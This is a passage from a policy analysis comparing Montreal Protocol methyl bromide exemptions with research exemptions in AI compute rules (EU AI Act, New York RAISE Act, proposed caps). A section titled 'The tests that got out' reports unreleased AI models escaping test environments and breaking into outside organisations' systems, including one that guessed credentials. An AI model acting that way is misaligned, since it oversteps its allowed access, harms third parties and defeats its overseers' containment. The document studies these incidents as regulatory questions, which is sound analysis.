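Although QPS use has no cap, world consumption has fallen in recent years, and NAPPO cites preliminary data that use per unit of international trade may also have declined. National rules, costs and better treatments can reduce use even when the treaty does not. Because the exemption has no expiry date, the legal permission remains for uses that no longer need it, but whether anyone still uses it depends on other things, including the price of the gas.

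### Whether exempt gas holds back substitutes

UNEP's task force listed the low price and plentiful supply of exempt methyl bromide among the obstacles to developing quarantine alternatives. A company that invests in a substitute has to compete with a cheap gas that fumigators already know how to use. New Zealand's experience supports this, since stripping the bark from logs became a more attractive alternative there once methyl bromide cost more.

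The task force also identified a problem that would exist without any exemption. Some potential substitutes, such as heat and bark removal, are hard to protect with patents, so a company that pays for years of trials may find its competitors selling the same treatment. Ending the exempt supply would increase demand for such methods but leave open who should pay to test them.

Research on alternatives continued under both exemptions while methyl bromide was still available. Critical-use exemptions required such research, and researchers and companies developed several alternative quarantine treatments while methyl bromide remained legal. The evidence that the exemptions slowed the adoption of alternatives is therefore stronger than the evidence that they prevented their invention. Many users had little reason to switch even after a substitute became available.

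### Pre-shipment as a test of the rival explanation

A simpler explanation for the different outcomes is that quarantine treatments are harder to replace than soil fumigation. If this were the whole explanation, the QPS exemption would have lasted because it was still justified, and its design would matter little.

Pre-shipment use is the best test because it has the same legal privileges as quarantine use but is much easier to replace. By 2009, UNEP's task force had identified several fumigants, available or near the market, that could treat grain as quickly and effectively as methyl bromide. TEAP now considers several pre-shipment alternatives at least as effective as methyl bromide and safer for people, the environment and the goods. If methyl bromide stayed in use only because it was hard to replace, most pre-shipment use should have disappeared, as critical uses did.

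The task force attributed 14 percent of an estimated 8,486 tonnes of quarantine and pre-shipment (QPS) use in 2007 to pre-shipment, or about 1,200 tonnes. In July 2026 TEAP put pre-shipment use at about 3,000 tonnes. Taken literally, the figures mean that pre-shipment use, which is easily replaced, more than doubled while quarantine use fell from about 7,300 tonnes to 5,000.

That comparison is too uncertain to establish growth, because the estimates come from different methods and many governments confuse the two categories. But even the lower figure is hundreds of times the size of Canada's last critical-use exemption, which Canada had to justify in detail. The difficulty of replacing methyl bromide probably explains much of the remaining quarantine use, but not why a large amount of replaceable pre-shipment use continued.

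One serious objection is that TEAP's finding is mainly about whether substitutes work, while the critical-use test also covered whether users could afford them. For example, phosphine made from tablets takes days to build up in a cargo, and a port may have no room for goods to wait. A few pre-shipment users might therefore have passed a test like the one for critical uses. The Parties do not know how many, because these users are not required to take one.

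Two exemptions for one chemical cannot establish whether well-justified exemptions generally tend to become loopholes. The two also differed in their users, pests, trading arrangements and legal design, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a cap or an expiry date. They do show that a loophole can persist inside an exemption that is still justified for other uses.

### Inhalers, aircraft and chemical factories

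The Parties to the Montreal Protocol also allowed CFCs for asthma inhalers under the older essential-use exemption, which gives a rough check on whether justified exemptions become loopholes. That exemption ended, and pressurised inhalers now use hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate. Companies are already replacing HFCs, and the first inhaler using a propellant with little warming effect has gone on sale in the United Kingdom.

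The inhaler case gives little help in choosing between the five-premise argument and the rival explanation. The category was narrow, the Parties controlled the amounts and permission expired, which fits the five-premise argument. But companies also found a replacement that patients could use, which fits the rival explanation equally well.

Halon 1301, a bromine-based gas that puts out fires, is a more informative case. Aircraft still rely on it in their engines and cargo holds, but the treaty has ended its production for fire protection, so airlines use recycled gas from old stocks. When governments requested essential-use exemptions for halons in 1993 and 1994, the treaty's experts found that no request qualified, because existing stocks were sufficient. They were much stricter about counting existing stocks than the United States later was with methyl bromide.

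TEAP's successive estimates show the supply running down. "Available" halon excludes gas tied up in equipment or reserved for long-term users.

| Year of estimate | Available halon 1301, tonnes | Expected to run out |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 15,500 | 2036–2056 |
| 2018 | 12,500 | 2032–2054 |
| 2022 | 7,620 | 2030–2049 |
| 2026 | 4,170–9,296 | 2031–2039 |

Scarcity can encourage the search for a substitute without guaranteeing that one is found. Halon is now valuable enough that shipowners often remove the cylinders before sending old ships to be broken up, and thieves take others on the way. Yet no replacement is in service for aircraft engines or cargo holds, even though new production of halon has ended. Aircraft designs now in production will depend on it for at least another 50 years, well after supplies are expected to run out.

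The deadline for change has also slipped. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, had called for new aircraft designs to stop using halon in cargo holds from about 2024. In 2025 it asked for a proposal for a later date and encouraged governments to explore an essential-use nomination for halon, so new production for fire protection could resume. The reason for such an exemption would still apply to this use, although the long reliance on old stocks may have weakened the pressure to redesign aircraft.

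The use of ozone-depleting substances as raw materials in factories is a closer parallel to QPS, since the treaty does not limit that use either. Reported production for this purpose, weighted by the damage the chemicals could do to ozone, roughly doubled from 328,902 tonnes in 1998 to 684,711 in 2022. Factories convert most of the material into other chemicals, which is why the limits exclude it, so the growth is not in itself a loophole. However, some of the material leaks, and the reason for the exclusion does not apply to that part.

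### Exemptions as the price of agreement

Without exemptions, governments might have refused to control methyl bromide at all, or might have agreed only to a later phase-out. The comparison so far leaves out this possibility because it takes the treaty as given. If governments would not have accepted the same restrictions without exemptions, it could be reasonable to accept a loophole to get them.

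The best-developed version of this defence comes from research on trade. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) studied escape clauses, which let a country suspend a commitment without breaking or leaving the agreement. In their model, two countries gain from low trade barriers, but each is tempted to protect its own firms. Unexpected events change the political pressure on each government in every period.

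A government under heavy pressure has three options. It can keep its commitment, abandon the agreement, or use the escape clause by raising barriers for a time, paying a penalty and then returning to cooperation. The countries negotiate the penalty before they start trading, and its size determines how well the agreement works:

| Penalty for using the clause | Result |
|---|---|
| Very low | Governments use it constantly, so the agreement lasts but achieves little |
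| Moderate | Governments use it under unusual pressure and then return to cooperation |
| Too high | Nobody uses it, and the agreement eventually collapses under a severe shock |

Escape clauses also make agreements easier to reach, because governments do not have to commit permanently to terms that might become unbearable. But governments must have to give something up when they use the clause, or they will "invoke it all the time".

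Trade records fit the claim that governments use an exemption less when using it carries a penalty. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate affected exporters or face retaliation. Governments invoked the clause 150 times from 1950 to 1994. They used anti-dumping rules, which carried no such penalty, more than 2,000 times after 1970. The two procedures covered different complaints, so the penalty may not explain the whole difference.

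The critical-use exemption resembled an escape clause with a moderate penalty. Governments had to gather evidence, submit to review and plan for an end to the use, and Rosendorff and Milner count similar burdens as penalties. Governments face almost none of these burdens for QPS use. They do not have to ask permission, compensate anyone or return to a limit later. By Rosendorff and Milner's reasoning, we should expect governments to use such an exemption continually, and many do.

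The model is a weaker guide to what the Parties should have negotiated. It assumes two identical countries, whereas the United States received about two-thirds of the first critical-use exemptions. Rosendorff and Milner acknowledge that a government easily swayed by special interests would want a smaller penalty, but they leave unequal countries for later research. The shocks in their model are also temporary, while a quarantine pest may remain a threat indefinitely. Some agreements have no escape clause at all. None of the arms-control treaties they mention seems to allow a temporary suspension, although some permit withdrawal. They attribute the lack of escape clauses to less domestic uncertainty in arms control.

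The treaty's own history gives the defence some support. In 1997 the Parties moved the phase-out date for developed countries from 2010 to 2005, and at the same meeting they set the conditions for critical uses. The older timetable would have allowed developed countries half their baseline in each of the five years from 2005 to 2009:

0.5 × 56,084 tonnes × 5 years ≈ 140,000 tonnes

For the same years the Parties approved about 51,000 tonnes of critical uses, 89,000 tonnes less than the old limit would have allowed. Actual use under that limit might have stayed well below it, but even at a quarter of baseline, roughly the American level in 2003, it would have reached about 70,000 tonnes. An earlier deadline with generous exemptions was therefore probably better for the ozone layer than a later one.

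This does not prove that the exemptions led the Parties to accept the earlier date. The Parties had already accepted the idea of exempting critical agricultural uses in 1995, and nobody can know what they would have agreed to without that exemption. The argument also justifies an exemption only when the deal is made. Countries that depended on treated exports may have needed the QPS exemption in 1992 to accept any controls on methyl bromide, but that does not explain why pre-shipment treatments with good substitutes should remain exempt in 2026.

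### Gareau's account of the negotiations

The sociologist Brian Gareau takes a less favourable view of the bargain. His book *From Precaution to Profit* (2013) draws on interviews and observation at the Parties' meetings from 2003 to 2007. The test for exempting essential uses of CFCs had been the general welfare, but the test for critical uses of methyl bromide was economic harm to particular users. Scott, in *Book Review*, identifies this change as a turning point in the book's argument.

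Gareau connects this change to a wider political shift towards markets and private-sector science. In his account, the new test increased economic rivalry between countries and pressured scientists to interpret evidence in line with their governments' positions. Environmental groups gained influence only when they argued in market terms. He presents the case as a warning to anyone who uses the Protocol as a model for other treaties.

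The account explains the early dispute well, since American officials defended their requests with estimates of growers' losses. Large CFC producers could profit from selling replacements, but the main methyl bromide producers had none to sell, so they had more reason to resist.

Scott questions how far the lesson extends, because methyl bromide is such a clear example of market reasoning that it may reveal little about agreements with more mixed rules. Gareau treats the case as an early sign of what could happen elsewhere, though he does not call it typical.

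Later events are a larger problem for the view that market reasoning was the main cause of lasting exemptions. The exemption with the market test ended, while the one that governments justified by protecting plants and preventing invasions still covers thousands of tonnes a year. The exempted amounts for Californian strawberries had already been falling for several years when *Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012) compared forecasts of harm to growers, consumers and trade with what had happened. Even NRDC, which had sued over the American exemptions, later called the end of large exemptions a milestone.

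Gareau (2015), in *Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide*, calls the Protocol the most successful global environmental agreement in history. He makes the more limited argument that the delay shows what can go wrong when governments and companies may put profit and politics ahead of precaution. This claim is easier to defend, because an exemption that eventually ends can still do most of its damage in its first few years, as the critical-use exemption did.

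## Research and safety exemptions in AI compute rules

The European Union's AI Act exempts scientific research without a cap, an expiry date or any need to apply, much as the Montreal Protocol exempts quarantine treatments. The Act regulates large AI models partly by how much computation was used to train them. It does not forbid anyone to train a large model, so its research exemption frees developers from duties rather than from a ban. Whether the exemption covers AI companies' internal tests became a practical question in 2026, after several companies' models got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems.

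### How a compute threshold works

To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators use it as a rough sign of how capable a model will be, because developers can estimate it before training starts. A common approximation for language models is:

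training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore takes:

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations

That model would cross both thresholds used under the AI Act. The table follows artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), which summarises draft guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive.

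| Training compute | How the Commission treats the model | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10²³ | General-purpose, if it can generate language, or images or video from text | Keep technical documentation, summarise the training data, have a copyright policy |
| 10²⁵ or more | Presumed to pose a systemic risk | Also notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, secure the model, report serious incidents |

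The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the lower threshold as typical of the compute used to train a model with one billion parameters on a large dataset. By the formula above, such a model would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold.

Crossing a compute threshold doesn't by itself determine a model's status. A weather-forecasting model can exceed 10²³ operations and still not count as general-purpose. A developer whose model exceeds 10²⁵ can submit evidence that it poses no systemic risk, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence.

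Developers are also allowed an error of up to 30 percent in their estimates, so the developer in the example could report 0.84 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the upper threshold. Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, because developers can use a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, a method called distillation. New York's law on advanced AI covers models made this way, according to National Law Review.

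All these rules attach duties to large training runs. Caps, which would forbid runs above a set amount of compute, so far exist only as proposals.

### What developers can leave out of the count

The Commission's guidelines also contain a research exemption, in their method for counting compute. Developers must count operations that contribute to the model's abilities, such as generating synthetic training data, including data they later discard. They can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, research-only runs and the training of auxiliary models.

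Suppose a company spends 3 × 10²⁵ operations on research-only runs and then trains its product with 0.9 × 10²⁵. It has used nearly four times the upper threshold in total, but only the final run counts, so the product stays below the threshold. The Protocol similarly leaves exempt methyl bromide used for quarantine out of the calculation.

This makes sense when the aim is to identify capable models, because a discarded experiment adds nothing directly to the model the company keeps. But the company may use what it learned from the experiment to train a better model with less compute. The company also initially classifies its own runs as research or product training, though it has to document its assumptions.

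### The two research exclusions in the AI Act

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* gives the text of both exclusions. Article 2(6) takes AI systems and models out of the Act, along with their output, if someone developed them and put them into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development on any system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. It adds that "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion", and that exempt activities must still comply with other EU law.

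The first exclusion depends on a model's purpose and can last as long as the model does, while the second ends when the model goes on the market or into service. Neither depends on compute, so a scientific model trained with 10²⁷ operations would qualify on the same terms as one trained on a laptop. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026 but left both exclusions unchanged.

The Act does not define scientific research. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, an analysis for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that the word "sole" makes the exclusion narrow, so a general-purpose model that scientists happen to use would not qualify. Recital 25, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading by stating that other AI systems used for research remain subject to the Act. The recital also treats "product-oriented" research separately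 from scientific research and exempts it only until release or first use.

Pistillo looks for the boundary between the two in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Research to develop a product or improve its manufacture is a separate category with no tonnage limit. REACH thus limits its research exemption by both amount and purpose, while the AI Act uses purpose alone.

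Pistillo applies these two tests to AI research:

| Work | Likely category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training a small model with a deliberate fault, to study whether safety training removes it | Scientific | Contained, and not meant to improve a product |
| Training models to study how their internal computations work | Scientific | Usually has no immediate use in a product |
| Developing training methods that fix vulnerabilities in current AI systems | Product-oriented | Improves existing products |
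| Making better use of the chips that train models | Product-oriented | Improves the training process |

The third row matters for safety research because the Act has no separate exemption for work meant to make AI safer, so such work has to qualify as science. On Pistillo's reading, a company that studies a flaw in a small test model may be exempt, but one that develops a way to remove the flaw from its products is not, at least once it has put the resulting model into use.

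Pistillo acknowledges that both tests have weaknesses. Some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, so a large project is not necessarily product development. The EU's data-protection law also treats privately funded research and technological development as scientific, regardless of scale. Purpose is hard to determine because a company can publish a new training method as a scientific result and then use it in its next product.

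*Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) points out that researchers routinely publish their models and code on public platforms alongside their papers. This could take them outside the Act's research exclusions and make them liable under it, even if they never meant to sell anything. A company that keeps its models private could then have a better claim to a research exemption than a university that shares them.

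### New York's exemption for universities

New York's RAISE Act exempts institutions rather than projects. The governor signed it in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law covers developers who have trained a model above a set amount of compute. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish safety protocols.

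Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the law exempts accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a New York consortium that provides computing power for research. National Law Review describes the university exemption as conditional, so academic status alone may not be enough to qualify.

Few universities could afford a training run large enough to fall under the law, so the exemption may have little effect at first. It still has a purpose, because the revenue test would not exclude the many large universities that take in more than $500 million a year. California's law uses the same compute and revenue thresholds but has no academic exemption, so a university that trained such a model would have duties under it.

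| | EU, scientific research | EU, work before release | New York, academic research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Anyone, for a model built and used only for science | Anyone, for a model not yet on the market or in service | Accredited colleges and universities, and Empire AI |
| Who decides? | The developer first; the Commission can dispute it later | The developer first; the Commission can dispute it later | Accrediting bodies settle which institutions count, but the university first judges what is academic research |
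| Is the amount limited? | No | No | The test is the institution and its work, not its compute |
| Does it end? | Only if the model gains another purpose | On release or first use | Only if the institution or its work no longer qualifies |

New York's exemption is harder for companies to exploit than the EU's exclusions, because a company can describe a project as research more easily than it can become an accredited university. However, New York's exemption does not cover a nonprofit safety laboratory outside a university. The EU's exclusions would, but they let those who benefit decide first whether they qualify, which is one of the five conditions in the earlier argument about how loopholes develop.

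### The tests that got out

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. At the end of the month, Anthropic said its models had hacked into three organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). Reuters reported that the European Commission was by then in talks with both companies (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test, after guessing credentials that it treated as part of the exercise.

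The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August. It first sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, adds that the security questions included whether companies run models in environments the models cannot break out of. OpenAI and Anthropic had already voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, reportedly found insufficient.

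*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales.

Before it can do so, it has to establish that the Act applied to the tests. Officials and lawyers have offered at least four readings:

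| Reading | When the Act starts to apply | Who has put it forward |
|---|---|---|
| Testing is exempt until release | When the company places the model on the market or puts it into service | Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer |
| Escape ends the exemption | When the model gets out and affects the EU market | An unnamed Commission official |
| Internal use can count as release | When the company starts using the model itself | The Commission, as a possibility; Pistillo, in detail |
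| Duties cover the model's whole life | When the main training run begins | The Commission |

Scannell's reading is closest to the ordinary meaning of Article 2(8). He told Euronews that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put into service an agent that escaped during development. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, describes the Act as product legislation. Its central concepts are placing a product on the market and putting it into service, and neither fits an accident with an unreleased model very well.

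The sentence on real-world testing helps the Commission somewhat, because an agent that attacks a real company is operating in the real world. But the wording seems to describe trials that a developer plans to run there, and OpenAI and Anthropic had meant to keep their tests contained. MLex (2026) also reports that it is unclear how the sentence applies to an escape.

The second reading comes from Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of a Euronews report. The official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but could enforce it if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official considered that condition met because Hugging Face has customers in the EU. The Commission reportedly compares the case to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

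Exempting tests only while the agent stays contained is appealing, because a contained test endangers few outsiders and an escaped agent can harm anyone. But the exemption then depends on how a test turns out instead of how carefully the company ran it. A company with poor containment would stay exempt until something went wrong. REACH avoids this problem by including controlled conditions in its definition of scientific research.

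On the third reading, it doesn't matter whether anything escapes. The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it for the developer's "own use in the Union". Pistillo argues that a company puts a system into service when it makes it available to its own staff in the Union, and that a general-purpose model inside the system then counts as being on the market. The Commission told MLex that internal use "might constitute market placement" and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty.

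Even if this reading is right, it may not cover every test. Pistillo thinks experiments before a company first uses a model remain exempt, so the Commission would need to show that the models were already in use, not just being tested. It would also need to show a connection to the EU, such as staff who use the system or its output there.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, notes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident. That description does not establish that science was the model's sole purpose, because a company that sells AI can also use a research model to develop products.

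The Commission's broadest position is that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce risks from the start of the main training run until the model's retirement. This is workable for a model that the company later releases, because the duties can then apply retroactively to its development. For a model that the company never releases, the position is hard to reconcile with Article 2(8) and with the official's assurance that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase.

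Some evidence suggests that the Commission applies duties to testing. According to Soares, it has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required after models escaped a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Such a reporting duty would make little sense if the Act exempted all testing before release. The Commission could still take a narrower view once a company challenges it in court.

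Even a favourable ruling would leave the Commission with limited means to prevent the next incident. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market, but these measures do little about a model that has not been released. Scannell told MLex that the AI Office cannot restrict models at all and that fines are its strongest tool. He appears to be wrong that it cannot restrict models, since Soares and the summary of the guidelines both describe that power, but in practice he is nearly right about unreleased ones.

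Product law usually exempts development because a product can't harm customers until someone sells it. Lagodinsky objects that the risk from advanced AI begins when the technology exists, not when the public gets access to it. If he is right, Article 2(8) is partly a loophole in the sense used for methyl bromide, because the reason for the exemption doesn't apply to dangerous tests. He thinks the Act would need updating if courts read the exemption broadly. Scannell considers the Act insufficient for the most advanced models however courts read the exemption.

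The size of that loophole is hard to measure. According to Bot Mutiny, independent experts who advise the Commission warned in October that many incidents may go unreported. A company that believes its tests are exempt has little reason under the Act to report them.

### What changes under a cap

Several proposals go beyond duties and call for limits or pauses. They include a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, and *A Narrow Path* by the campaign group ControlAI. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen offered to bring the leading companies together to discuss it, but a Commission spokesperson said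 the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards.

A research exemption would be worth far more under a cap than under the present rules. Take the model that needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations:

| | Threshold at 10²⁵ that triggers duties | Cap at 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Without an exemption | The company can train the model but must manage its risks | The company cannot train the model |
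| With a research exemption | The company avoids the duties | The company can train a model that its competitors cannot |

A company has a much stronger reason to call a project research under a compute cap than under a compute threshold. If it loses its exemption, it has to abandon the project under a cap, but only has to do more work under a threshold. Growers after the methyl bromide phase-out were in a similar position to companies under a cap, because they couldn't use the gas without an exemption.

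The EU's counting method leaves out research-only runs, which makes sense for judging how capable one finished model is. But if a cap is meant to slow the development of more capable AI, those runs may be part of what it is meant to restrict, because developers use them to find better training methods. Under the EU's method, the company in the earlier example could use 3 × 10²⁵ operations for research and still report fewer than 10²⁵.

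Safety research presents a harder choice, because the kind of slowdown Amodei wants would achieve little if it also stopped that research. Much of the work Pistillo calls scientific uses small models and would probably fit under a cap without an exemption. Research that requires training a model above the cap would need one. Regulators would also find this research the hardest to separate from product development, because a company that trains a very large model to study its safety could then use or sell it.

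## Designing a research or safety exemption to a compute limit

A government writing a safety exemption has to decide which work counts as safety research, even though a single training run can make a model both safer and more capable. The methyl bromide record is relevant mainly to the rules that come after that decision, which cover caps, reviews, renewals and reports. Applying the record to AI is an inference, and the AI proposals below do not depend on it.

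### Purpose, method or effect

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defines AI safety projects as those that aim to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Many researchers would accept that definition, but an official cannot observe a project's aim, and a company may want its product to be both safer and better.

Reviewers could instead assess the research method. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), mainstream AI research demonstrates what a system can do, while alignment research has to demonstrate what a system cannot be made to do. An applicant would have to name a failure and try hard to produce it. This would exclude much ordinary product work, but reviewers would be assessing only the experiment, not the model. A company could train an extremely capable model under the exemption, try every attack it could think of, and keep the model afterwards.

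Recent proposals for slowing AI development classify work mostly by its effect. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, count compute as used for capability research if the work makes AI at all more capable, even when it also makes AI safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. They leave "narrow safety activities" unrestricted, but would consider dropping that exclusion if it proved too hard to judge which activities qualify.

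*SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a project that an effect test would exclude from an exemption. Its developers first trained a model to be more capable in general, then trained it on safety, values and general ability together. They chose this order because models tended to lose their safety training when later trained on harder tasks, and because a more capable model was better at understanding instructions and avoiding unsafe answers. The whole project could qualify as safety research under a purpose test, but probably none of it would under Dean and Larsen's rule.

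However, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety and capability are only partly correlated, and that training aimed at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability more than general improvement would predict. Reviewers could therefore ask applicants for evidence of a safety benefit separate from any gain in capability. Such evidence would not settle every case. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that research on forecasting AI capabilities might enable dual-use advances that cancelled out its benefits.

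The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tries to avoid the question. The group, which forecasts AI progress, expects most research to be a mixture and doubts that regulators could separate the parts, because companies know much more about their own work than regulators do. Its proposal would require companies to spend a minimum share of their compute on research whose results and, with limited exceptions, code they publish. A company that used this share to improve its models would pay the full cost and give the benefit to its competitors.

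Publishing the research removes much of the commercial reason to cheat, but a published advance can still speed up the whole field. The AI Futures Project would therefore start the exemption at about 5 percent of compute, which is low enough to tolerate even if companies spent all of it on capabilities. It would raise the share to perhaps 25 percent if the results were good.

### Three test cases

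The conditions in the last column are inferences from the methyl bromide record.

| Project | By purpose | By effect | Condition for an exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a large model to study its faults | Safety | Capability | No existing model would do, and the developer uses the new one for nothing else |
| Training a model to monitor other models | Safety | Usually not capability | The developer uses it only for monitoring |
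| A university run above the limit | Depends on the project | Capability, if the model is general | The same review that a company would face |

The first case is the hardest. Suppose researchers train a model above the limit to find out whether such models learn to hide their aims. The study is real safety research, but it leaves the developer with a model that nobody else may train. The developer could sell it, use it to write code or train a smaller model on its output. An exemption would have to forbid all three uses, and perhaps require the developer to delete the model when the study ends.

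Under the EPA's rule, American nurseries had to offset exempt gas they used on plants that did not qualify. Similarly, if companies held compute allowances, one that put a model trained under the exemption into a product could lose allowances equal to the exempt compute used to train it.

Monitoring models are easier. Dean and Larsen list safeguard classifiers, which check for misuse, separately from research, and allocate them 4 percent of an example company's compute. The company's log would link each monitoring job to the work it monitors, so an auditor could spot a job that isn't linked to any work. Many monitoring models would be small enough to train under a limit anyway. Large ones are riskier because a model that can recognise sabotage in a program can probably also grade programs, and a developer could use those grades to train a model that programs better.

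*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would reach the lower threshold in about a week. They would need nearly two years to reach the upper one, while 1,600 chips would need about a week. Few university laboratories could reach the upper threshold by themselves, but a consortium could.

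New York's law would exempt such a run because of who conducts it. That is easy to check, but an academic model is no safer than a company's, and universities are more likely to publish theirs. Scher and colleagues would instead let the treaty's technical body authorise "safety evaluations" and other activities it considers safe, even above the ban. Exemptions would then depend more on the project than on the institution, but the list of activities is open-ended. Its limits would be up to the body's director and to the United States and China, which could each veto a decision.

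### What a cap changes

The following numbers are invented. A country uses 100 units of training compute a year, of which 10 are exempt. It reduces ordinary use to zero in equal steps over five years. In the first version, the exemption stays capped at 10 units and researchers have to renew their permission every year. In the second, exempt use has no cap and grows by 15 percent a year:

10 × 1.15⁵ ≈ 20 units

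In the third, companies also relabel 20 units of ordinary work as safety research at the start:

(10 + 20) × 1.15⁵ ≈ 60 units

| Year | Total use, exemption capped at 10 | Total use, no cap | Total use, no cap and 20 units relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 82 | 84 | 91 |
| 2 | 64 | 67 | 82 |
| 3 | 46 | 51 | 74 |
| 4 | 28 | 35 | 66 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 60 |

Relabelling does far more damage than growth. By the fifth year, growth has added 10 units to the original exempt work, while the relabelled work has reached 40. A government should therefore worry most about the first classification, when companies have the most ordinary work to move. The exempt share would not reveal the problem, because it reaches 100 percent in all three versions.

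The history of methyl bromide supports the assumption that users will relabel controlled uses as exempt better than it supports the assumption that exempt use will grow by 15 percent a year. American nurseries fumigated soil under the quarantine exemption, while other countries treated the same practice as a controlled use. But world quarantine use did not grow by close to 15 percent a year, and it has recently fallen. Exempt compute might grow faster, since a company could use it to train a model that its competitors are not allowed to train.

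A cap also has to be low to be of much use. Despite a cap, the Parties allowed more new American supply for 2005 than the country had consumed two years earlier. The AI Futures Project starts with an amount of compute that would be tolerable even if companies misused all of it, which is a sensible way to avoid setting the cap too high.

When demand exceeded a cap, honest researchers would get less compute than they needed. If companies applied for 30 units, including the 20 relabelled ones, and officials divided the 10 available units in proportion to the requests, the original safety work would get only 3.3 units. A cap therefore protects the limit, but it protects the research only if somebody also checks the applications.

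Safety researchers could also object that their needs are unpredictable. If a widely used model began to behave dangerously, they might need a lot of compute within days. A small reserve that they could use first and justify afterwards, like the emergency allowance for methyl bromide, would answer much of this objection if the rule defined an emergency. UNEP's Decision IX/7, which created the methyl bromide allowance, did not define one.

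### Who checks, and how quickly

American fumigators certify their own quarantine purchases, which makes errors hard to find. Outside review of critical uses worked better, but a full round took three years. That would be too slow for a compute limit. Larsen and Dean (2026), in the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that capping capability research at 15 percent of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by one year. Honest researchers who had to wait three years for permission would get it only after that extra year was over.

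Reviewers could save time by concentrating on the largest projects. Westover and Sheffield consider activities that use little compute negligible for this purpose, so researchers could certify small experiments themselves. For the rest, Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that they classify as non-capability work, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to appear. If a share *f* of that compute is misclassified, the chance that at least one such project appears in a sample of 30 is:

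1 − (1 − *f*)³⁰

The chance that the sample includes misclassified compute is about 96 percent if a tenth of the compute is misclassified, but 45 percent if a fiftieth is. A sample would almost certainly include relabelling on the scale of the example above, though whoever checks the sample would still have to recognise a misleading description.

Verifying claims may be the weak point of any review. MBTOC gave governments the benefit of the doubt when it could not verify their claims, and AI reviewers would know even less about a company's unpublished methods. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error could exceed the share that an exemption is meant to protect,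 since their example company devotes 4 percent of its compute to non-capability research.

### Yearly or permanent permission

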